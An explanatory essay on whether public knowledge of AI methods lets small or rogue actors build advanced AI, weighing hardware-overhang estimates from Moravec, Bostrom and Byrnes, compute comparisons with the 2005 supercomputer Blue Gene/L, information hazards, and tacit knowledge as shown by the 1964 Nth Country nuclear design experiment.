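# Open technical knowledge and who can build advanced AI

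## What it takes to build an AI system, and the argument in outline

Knowledge of how to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of security threats, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) give the example of programs that search other software for flaws. A company can use such a program to repair its own products, and a criminal can use the same program to find a way in. More generally, Brundage and colleagues argue that human intelligence serves good and bad purposes, so the ability to automate it does too. They doubt that researchers can avoid the problem just by staying away from harmful projects.

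Some writers on AI safety worry that the open spread of this knowledge is itself dangerous. Roughly, they think that computers are already fast enough for advanced AI, or soon will be, that the missing part is knowing how to program them, and that this knowledge will spread quickly once somebody has it. A rogue actor, meaning a person, group or state willing to build or use AI in violation of law or widely shared safety norms, could then build a dangerous system without the support of a large institution. Whether they are right depends on what it takes to build an AI system, and on the kind of system.

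### The four inputs

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, in which a program learns a task from a very large number of examples. Older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Deep learning requires four inputs: data, compute, methods and skilled people.

Data are the examples, which for a leading model include text, images and sound from across the internet. People have to collect, clean, filter and sometimes label them by hand. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a system. It comes mostly from specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Methods are the designs, algorithms and code. Most leading models share one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Skilled people choose among the methods, find out why a run has failed and decide what to try next.

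Not all sources list the same four ingredients. Ben Buchanan's "AI triad", in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, consists of data, algorithms and computing power, and leaves people out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists data, specialised labour and compute. An older essay, O'Reilly's *The dynamic forces shaping AI*, lists talent as one of four ingredients. According to the essay, algorithms were free to download and anyone with modest capital could rent compute, but people able to build the most advanced systems were scarce.

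Compute no longer looks so easy to get, at least for the best systems. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note that training at this scale is also a hard engineering problem, so a buyer with plenty of compute but no talented researchers may still produce a weak model.

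Of these inputs, only methods and part of what skilled people bring are knowledge. Much skill is tacit, which means that people gain it by practice and written instructions do not fully convey it. An argument about the spread of knowledge therefore holds only if the remaining inputs, including data and compute, are cheap or at least easy to find.

### Training, weights and inference

A neural network, the kind of program that deep learning produces, consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights. The model makes a prediction from an example, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A large model goes through billions or trillions of examples in this way.

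Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training gives the model a broad base of information and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training adapts the model to particular uses, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. It needs less compute than pre-training but much more human labour.

Inference is running the finished model, which computes an answer to a user's question with the weights it already has. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. But newer "reasoning" systems work through intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute per question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of improvement since January 2025 to this extra work and to post-training. So hardware can also limit someone who only wants to run a strong model.

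A model's weights are a file, so anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without having trained anything. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight. The developer cannot recall it afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring them. Open-weight models complicate any argument about knowledge, because downloading a model takes far less knowledge than training one.

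The unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the law blog Inside Privacy. A machine doing 10^15 FLOP per second, a speed no supercomputer reached until 2008, would need nearly 3,200 years for a run of that size. A hundred thousand chips of the same speed would need about twelve days if they never idled, but in practice they do, so the run takes longer.

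### Why AI differs from a technology that needs uranium

A nuclear bomb also depends on knowledge, and much of the basic physics has been public for decades. But a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium as well, and enriching uranium takes an industrial plant that inspectors and intelligence agencies can look for. Governments can guard these materials, so the openness of the physics matters less.

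In AI, Brundage and colleagues observe, hardware such as powerful computers may be costly for an attacker to obtain, but software and scientific findings are generally much easier to get. Many papers come with source code, and other people reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. If an ordinary computer were enough to build advanced AI, governments would have no scarce material to control as they do with uranium.

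The nearest parallel to uranium is the chip supply. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US government commission on China wrote for Congress, explains that the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing tiny circuits with very short wavelengths of light. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines for it, which is a narrower chokepoint than uranium has. The parallel is otherwise loose, because a training run does not use up the chips, cloud companies rent them by the hour, and a copy of the finished weights contains no chips. Computing power also becomes more common over time. O'Reilly notes that for roughly a dollar an hour, anyone could rent a cloud machine as fast as the leading supercomputers of the early 1990s. The contrast with uranium is therefore clear for a system that needs little compute, but less clear for one that needs 10^26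 FLOP.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in order, the argument has five premises.

1. Hardware sufficient for advanced AI existed by the mid-2000s.
2. What remained missing was knowledge.
3. Such knowledge spreads widely.
4. Small or rogue actors can turn it into working systems.
5. More builders means more danger.

The conclusion is that open access to technical knowledge is itself a risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls risks that arise from the spread of true information "information hazards."

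This argument combines the views of several authors, who did not write to support one another. The hardware premise comes from attempts to compare computers with the brain, such as Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which extrapolates processor speeds until they match an estimate of the brain's capacity. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) clearly state the premise about missing knowledge in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from an early AI safety institute. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and reported that most of the field also saw software as the bottleneck.

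Together these two premises describe a hardware overhang, in which machines are already powerful enough for a capability and only the software is missing. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) argues that if the software for human-level intelligence came late, computers would already be cheap and plentiful, and copies of the new AI could soon outnumber people.

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) brings together the remaining premises in a short note about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Asya Bergal considered a scenario in which very many people become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. She thought this more likely if software is the constraint, if organisations are bad at keeping software secret, and if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. Her evidence was that, in machine learning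 at the time, large organisations made most of the progress, but smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She also suggested that openness might persist because a secretive laboratory may have trouble recruiting. Bergal was not sure that the scenario deserved its own category, and asked readers for their views.

Her version requires only that the compute available to individuals grow quickly, so it does not need the mid-2000s date. This seems meant to cover the case that matters, since a supercomputer in a national laboratory in 2005 was no help to a person at home. If premise 1 is wrong about the date, the argument could still hold with a later one, provided that small actors can afford the hardware by the time they have the knowledge.

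In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) assume that anyone with access to a dangerous technology has some small chance of causing a disaster with it, so the total risk rises as falling prices give more people access. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for restrictions on such technologies in 2000.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) comes closest to stating the full argument in one place. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system would need about one consumer gaming GPU, for training as well as inference. He thinks the missing piece is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which the human cortex has and today's language models lack. Researchers are looking for it with small experimental models and posting their results in public, and he thinks trying to regulate this work is hopeless. Once they find and develop it, he expects tens of thousands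 of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence, a system that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. He does not say that the necessary hardware dates to the mid-2000s. His fear also depends less on numbers than premise 5 does, because he thinks the first such system could be enough for catastrophe.

One commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* doubts that small actors would be among the first to build superintelligence. The commenter expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. They add that today's language models took many years of research and development, even though a thirty-page guide could convey their core. Byrnes replies that a new kind of system would look impressive only when it was nearly finished, perhaps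 0 to 30 person-years of work from superintelligence, which leaves little time for anyone to build up a lead. It also seems that ideas that took years to find could be passed on quickly, since such a short guide could convey them.

### Three meanings of "advanced AI"

"Advanced AI" can refer to three different targets:

- an earlier level, which the leaders reached some time ago;
- the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, or frontier models;
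- human-level AI, a general system as capable as a human or more so.

A premise can hold for one target and fail for another. Premise 4, for example, is that small actors can build working systems. Pilz and colleagues cite figures showing that training a program to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then, almost anyone could afford to train a system to that level. The premise fails at the frontier for individuals and most groups who want to train from scratch, because they, unlike some states, do not have hundreds of millions of dollars.

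The hardware claim (premise 1) also depends on which AI system is meant. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the computers of that time were powerful enough for that task. They were far too weak to train a 2025 frontier model using 2025 methods.

Whether knowledge spreads widely (premise 3) also depends on the kind of system. Methods for older systems are in public papers and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited public knowledge of how companies develop the most advanced models, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues described an open culture in 2018. For human-level AI, the premise is a forecast, because a method must exist before it can spread. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they did not know how to build such a system.

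A level of capability that the leading developers passed years ago can still be dangerous when more people reach it. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of those who spend the most on compute, and to come within reach of others as costs fall. This poses no significant danger for a capability like reading handwritten digits, but it would be dangerous for more people to be able to train a model that helps design a biological weapon.

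The hardest disagreement about human-level AI is over what is still missing (premise 2). Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think today's language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If they are right, a good part of what is missing may be compute, and the likely builders are the owners of very large data centres. Byrnes instead expects human-level AI to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, which would make those data centres unnecessary.

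## Whether the necessary hardware existed by the mid-2000s

The mid-2000s date comes from comparing computers with brains, so it depends on an estimate of how many operations per second the brain performs. These estimates differ enormously.

### Two estimates of the brain

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, starts with the retina. This thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye finds edges and movement in an image, a job that robot vision programs also do. A human retina handles about ten images a second, each of about a million points. The programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. So a computer that matches the retina has to carry out

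100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplies by 100,000 and gets 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

Shared among 100 billion neurons, that is 1,000 instructions a second each. Moravec admits that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send out a thousand finely timed pulses in a second. His figure assumes very efficient programs that imitate what clusters of about a thousand neurons do together, without following each neuron. Such programs existed for simple vision. For the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of the higher thinking, nobody knew enough to write them, as Bostrom notes in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*

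Bostrom therefore treated 10^14 as a lower figure and calculated an upper one by assuming that a computer must simulate every neuron separately. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals a second through each synapse and 5 bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

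The choice of the retina drew criticism straight away. Anders Sandberg, writing alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, noted that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would cut the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13. Sandberg took this to mean that Moravec's figure was too small, but the arithmetic implies it was too large. He also counted signals passing between small columns of cortex, which gave him 10^16. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, and that he might be wrong in either direction. For its volume, the retina may do more computing than ordinary brain tissue because vision matters so much, or less because it has to stay thin and transparent.

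In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec also uses chess to check his estimate of human processing power. By his measure, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power, and he finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain to chess. This check is weak, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

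### The fastest computer of 2005

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching 10^14 would take a little over six doublings. If speed doubled every 12 months, that would happen in early 2004, and if it doubled every 18 months, in early 2007. Bostrom was slightly more cautious and predicted 2004 to 2008. For the upper figure of 10^17, which needs sixteen doublings, he predicted 2015 to 2024.

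The forecast for the lower figure, Moravec's estimate, was right. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it, reaching 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second. Speeds had doubled about every 13 months since 1997. The Blue Gene/L result seems to be the best basis for saying that hardware sufficient for advanced AI existed by the mid-2000s.

The same postscript also gives a much higher estimate, based on the Blue Brain project. A Swiss institute and IBM began that project in 2005 and planned to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in realistic detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, nearly 80,000 times what Blue Gene/L could do. He had always thought that a much cruder simulation would be enough, but no one had built one that worked.

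Even on the lower figure, Bostrom's 2005 date applied to the world's best experimental supercomputers, not to the machines AI researchers had. He allowed up to ten more years, to between 2014 and 2018, for people working on general AI to get machines of that speed. Moravec doubted that anyone would use such a machine for AI, because it would tie up a rare $20 million asset to produce one artificial human when real humans were plentiful and cost much less. He expected AI research to wait until the computing power became affordable.

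### What a brain's worth of computing cost

Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, converted Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second and found that this much computing cost about $3 an hour in 2015. If his estimate, her conversion and her prices were right, and hardware mattered a lot more than software, then "we would already be in the robot revolution". There was no robot revolution, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong.

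On Grace's price trend, the cost of computing falls by a factor of ten every four years. Extended back to 2005, the trend gives roughly $1,000 an hour for one brain's worth of computing at human speed. A rich company could have paid that for a while, but a person working at home hardly could have. Moravec expected affordable machines in the 2020s, when the hardware would cost about $1,000 in total. Grace thought somebody would build a human-level system once the hardware cost $1 million, which on the same trend would happen a little over a decade before it reached $1,000.

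Other estimates of the brain's computing power imply much higher prices. At the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second, matching the brain would have cost $1,000 an hour in 2015. A 2008 report by Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain at three levels of detail, which would have cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour.

A 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith did not narrow the range much. According to the summary in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes pass through the brain's synapses every second, and each may be equivalent to 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Blue Gene/L was 26 times as fast as the low estimate requires but about 400 times too slow for the high one.

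The size of any hardware overhang depends on how much computing power it takes to match a brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, note that in November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached 10^16 FLOP per second and the five-hundredth fastest reached 10^13. The fastest could have run about a hundred human-level programs at once if a brain needs 10^14 FLOP per second, but not even one at full speed if a brain needs 10^17. They add that nobody has a reliable way to convert the "operations" in brain estimates into FLOP, so all these comparisons are rough.

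### Whether speed was what AI lacked

An overhang also requires software to be what limits AI, but in 1998 Moravec thought the limit was hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 computing became far cheaper, but funding for each AI project fell just as fast, and projects moved from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. AI programs therefore ran at about 1 MIPS for three decades, which Moravec equated with the brainpower of an insect. In the 1990s the speed rose past 100 MIPS, and machines began to read text and recognise speech.

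Hanson objected that chess, speech and handwriting were fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought raw speed was the limit there. Those researchers had instead chosen fields where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and in Hanson's view Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help with that.

When pressed, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would emerge if a few researchers suddenly received 100 teraops each. That is 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Blue Gene/L would have offered AI in 2005. He also sketched a simple model in which a fixed budget buys either ordinary workstations for a thousand researchers or a $10 million machine for each of ten. The thousand get enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, and the ten get it in year 14. But he said that many discoveries depend on luck, which "depends on having enough lottery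 tickets", and he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by year 14.

This counts against the mid-2000s date even if 10^14 is the right number. With one suitable machine, Blue Gene/L, in a nuclear weapons laboratory, AI researchers would have had very few chances to try.

### Training takes far more than running

All of these figures are for running a human-level program, which somebody must first train. Moravec knew this from the speech programs of his day, which took months or years to train, although each customer then got a copy that worked at once. He imagined robot makers training their programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer. If the robot needs 10^14 operations a second, the supercomputer would need about 10^17, or some 400 times the speed of Blue Gene/L.

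Language models allow a more exact comparison, because researchers have estimated how much computing went into them. Dividing that total by the speed of Blue Gene/L gives the time the machine would have needed. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the sum is

(2 × 10^21 FLOP) ÷ (2.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 7.7 million seconds,

or about three months. GPT-2 could continue a text in passable English but tended to lose the thread after a few paragraphs. Later models would have taken much longer.

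| Training run | Total FLOP | Time on Blue Gene/L at full speed | Time at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 2 × 10^21 | 3 months | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 38 years | 95 years |
| A run about half the size of GPT-4's (2023) | 10^25 | 1,200 years | 3,000 years |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 57,000 years | 140,000 years |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok-3 come from *Compute-intensive models*, a table by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI systems. The figure for GPT-2 is the least certain, because OpenAI never published how long it trained the model. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) estimates from an outsider's report that GPT-2 went through its training text about 42 times, but he calls the numbers shaky. Even if the figure were off by a factor of two or three, the answer would still be in months.

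Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so Blue Gene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, could have generated over 700 tokens a second at full speed if the trained weights had been available. That is enough for dozens of conversations at once. Training GPT-3 on the same machine would have taken until the 2040s.

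The full-speed figures overstate what Blue Gene/L could have done in training, because no large machine keeps all its processors busy. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, assume that modern training reaches 30 to 50% of the chips' top speed, and Blue Gene/L might well have done worse. It got its speed from a huge number of modest processors, so the software would have had to split the model into many pieces and constantly pass results between them. Each processor's memory would also have had to hold its share of the weights and the extra numbers that training keeps for every weight. Moravec had a similar problem in 1992 with the CM-2, a machine with 4,096 small processors. He told Hanson that he had tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto it and never got more than about 40 MIPS, when the workstation on his desk already reached 20.

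A computer's speed also depends on the format of the numbers it uses. Supercomputer rankings count operations on 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. AI training now mostly uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and chips designed for these do many more operations a second. Engineers in 2005 could presumably have built a faster machine for AI for the same money by giving up precision. They would also have needed text to train on. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Reddit opened only in 2005, though another collection of text might have worked.

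### GPT-2 with the methods of 2026

The three-month figure is based on the methods of 2019. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model that slightly beat GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. According to his note, quoted in Willison (2026), the training took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original. A week later, the record in nanochat, Karpathy's public project, had fallen to 2.76 hours.

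An H100 does at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so eight could do at most about 9 × 10^19 operations in 3.04 hours. That is less than a twentieth of the estimate for the original GPT-2. At full speed, Blue Gene/L would have taken just under four days to do that many operations.

Most of the saving would probably carry over to an old machine, though some would not, because programmers have tuned the code to the H100. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, looked at a similar contest to train a smaller version of GPT-2. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the time fell mainly because training needed fewer FLOP. A method that needs fewer FLOP would also speed up training on a computer from 2005.

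Premise 1 holds in a limited way for an earlier level such as GPT-2's. The fastest computer of 2005 was powerful enough, but its owners lacked the method. Hardly anyone else had the hardware. Individuals could not have trained GPT-2 even with complete instructions, because a desktop PC of the time did very roughly 10^10 operations a second and would have needed almost 300 years for Karpathy's run.

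The same twentyfold saving would cut GPT-3's training time from 38 years to under two, and that of the 10^25 FLOP run to about 60 years. It is unclear whether the saving would be the same, though, since METR warns that training a model with 124 million weights probably looks very different from training one with more than 100 billion. At the frontier, the premise fails by a wide margin even with the saving, because developers already use the new methods and still need more computing every year. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, each of which would have taken Blue Gene/L at least 12,000 years to train.

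### A brain-like method

None of this refutes Byrnes, who expects human-level AI to come from a different kind of program. In his "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, a small team finds a new learning method and builds a superintelligence with very little computing. He wrote in 2025 that the method would need 1,000 times less training compute than language models used in 2022. That would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or two and a half years on Blue Gene/L.

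Byrnes's main reason is that the brain is a working example of such a method. Bostrom had made a similar case in 1998. Experimenters redirected visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, and the region became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille by touch. Results like these suggest that much of the cortex runs one general learning method, and Bostrom thought that as few as two or three learning rules might be enough. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough to copy them. This did not happen, and in 2025 Byrnes wrote that nobody knew how the cortex works. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable invention for long, but gives wheels on suitcases as an exception.

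Byrnes uses low values in Carlsmith's calculation: at most 10^14 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike. He considers the resulting 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper limit, since a program would not have to imitate neurons at all. A laptop, for example, can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes guesses, admittedly without justification, that performing the brain's computations directly might save a factor of 100.

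The Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, about a third as many as the supercomputer Blue Gene/L. In January 2023 Byrnes thought it 75% likely that one PC with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, after researchers had spent a few years making the method efficient. Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 of the cards by then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in a remark that Byrnes quotes, saying he would not be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit AGI onto a home computer from 1995, but that getting close might take a hundred years or a thousand. If that is possible, people have had sufficient hardware at home for three decades without becoming more dangerous. The existence of such hardware is worrying only if someone can find the program while the hardware is still around.

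Byrnes's claim about training rests on a comparison with people. By age 20, an engineer's brain has done about 20 times the computing it does in a year of work. Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that the same ratio might be several hundred million for AI systems like today's language models. At 10^14 FLOP per second, twenty years of learning come to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which Blue Gene/L could have done in under eight years. With the higher ratio, training would take around 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times as much as Grok-3. Byrnes does not have a good explanation for the difference but attributes it mostly to different algorithms.

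Even with the lower ratio, one RTX 4090 would need 24 years for that much computing. Training on a single gaming card is therefore practical only if the factor of 100 is also right, which would cut the time to about three months. A small group could buy more cards, but much of the scenario still depends on the factor of 100, which the author does not defend.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each synapse, or 100 terabytes for the brain. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he assumed for an ordinary gaming PC. In 2024 he raised his guess to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his overall estimate. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft,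 argued that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also questions the speed of the card. An RTX 4090 reaches 10^14 FLOP per second only on dense matrix multiplication, which uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. Most synapses in the brain are silent at any moment, so a program that copied this sparse activity might use each number only once per fetch. The card can fetch about 10^12 bytes a second. If every operation needed a new byte, it would manage only 10^12 operations a second, a hundredth of Byrnes's upper limit. Byrnes replies that the card could read through everything a person knows 100 times a second, which he thinks is very likely enough for thinking at human speed. With his corrected figure for memory, it would be 10 times a second.

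Byrnes thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with far more computing. A commenter on his 2025 essay gives a reason to expect this, at least at first. Evolution works in small steps, so the brain's method is probably a collection of many improvements that were each useful on their own, and researchers are unlikely to find them all at once. The first human-level program might then need a large data centre.

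Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also expected human-level AI to need much more than a gaming PC. In early 2023 their median estimate was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second to run a system on a par with humans, five years after such a system was first demonstrated. Byrnes suspects that they assumed no important improvements in algorithms, or had in mind a test that a huge language model could pass. Blue Gene/L was more than 1,000 times too slow even to run such a system if the forecasters are right, but fast enough if Byrnes is. People outside a few large institutions had to wait until the 2020s for hardware that fast.

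## Which knowledge can be written down and which has to be learned by practice

Once people outside large institutions can afford the hardware, the argument depends on premise 2, that knowledge is what they still lack. Knowledge, in a loose sense, includes both a training dataset and an engineer's intuition that a training run is about to go wrong. Anyone can copy the dataset, but the engineer may need months or years to teach someone else that intuition.

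### Four kinds of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists six ways in which true information can reach people and create a risk. The four relevant here also occur in AI, although most of Bostrom's examples concern weapons, crime and rivalry.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI, the data could be a cleaned and filtered training dataset or, more seriously, a file of model weights.

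An idea hazard is a risk that comes from a general idea, even without the details. One example from AI is scaling up, the idea that a language model becomes more capable when developers make it larger and train it on more text. Bostrom also includes merely showing that something is possible. When OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples, other companies learned that a model of that size might be worth paying for, even though OpenAI kept the weights private.

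An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that is already public. Bostrom reasons that a person who wants to do harm has countless options, and saves time if somebody singles out the most promising. Trying to hide an idea can have the same effect, because people infer that it is valuable. OpenAI may have created such a hazard in February 2019, when it announced that it was withholding the larger versions of GPT-2. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), OpenAI was worried about people mass-producing fake reviews and fake news. The announcement also pointed out those uses to anyone who had not thought of them.

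A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a firm's procedures or the way it organises its staff. An AI company might copy how a successful rival divides its chips between small experiments and large runs, or whom it keeps on call at night in case a run fails.

How much anyone gains from open technical knowledge depends on what they can already do. Bostrom writes that a general idea may be enough for "a suitably prepared developer", who can work out the details. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) arranges what researchers can share on a scale of eight steps: a bare idea, a concept paper, an outline of the code, a detailed paper, training data, a trained model, source code and a ready-made product. The less they share, the more expertise an outsider needs. For large language models, a trained model now seems to belong above source code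 on this scale, because it is useful straight away, while source code is of little use to someone who cannot pay for a training run.

### Skill that the text leaves out

All eight steps on the scale consist of things that people can write down or store in a file, so tacit knowledge does not fit on it. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and that perhaps nobody can.

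The idea that some knowledge can't be written down goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist in mid-20th-century Britain, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He used it to argue against state planning of science, because a state could never possess such personal knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an example from the 1930s. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but builders elsewhere often could not get one to work without one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

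If building AI depends on skills that have to be learned by practice, papers and code are not enough, and premise 3 (that the knowledge spreads widely) would hold only for the part that people can write down. Most of the evidence on whether lacking these skills stops people comes from weapons programmes.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb from published sources alone. Officials were worried that an unknown "Nth country" might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, reports that the physicists could ask for unclassified computer support but had to avoid secret material. They also had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing,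 because the managers feared that a surprised look might give something away.

A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took three. The physicists chose the harder of two known designs, partly because they found it more interesting. They thought the result was credible without a test explosion. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them afterwards that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion.

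The historian Alex Wellerstein does not think this proves that the design would have worked. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) points out that censors removed almost everything about the design from the public report. In what remains of its critique, Livermore remarked that its detailed calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have reached a few kilotons at most, if it exploded at all. The three physicists had no test explosions to check their equations against, while American and Soviet designers could trust theirs because they had checked them against thousands.

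The records released since he wrote weaken his case a little. Frank told officials at the briefings that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice called the design workable. The details that could settle the matter are still secret.

Even a complete success would not show that anyone with access to a library can design a bomb. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers did not, so they had already benefited from what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. They built nothing, and the report estimated that plants to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The AI equivalent of their work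 would be a detailed plan for a training run that nobody has carried out.

### Copying a bomb from its plans

Several countries went on to build bombs, some with stolen or inherited plans. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) used this history and designers' recollections to argue that the skill could disappear. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

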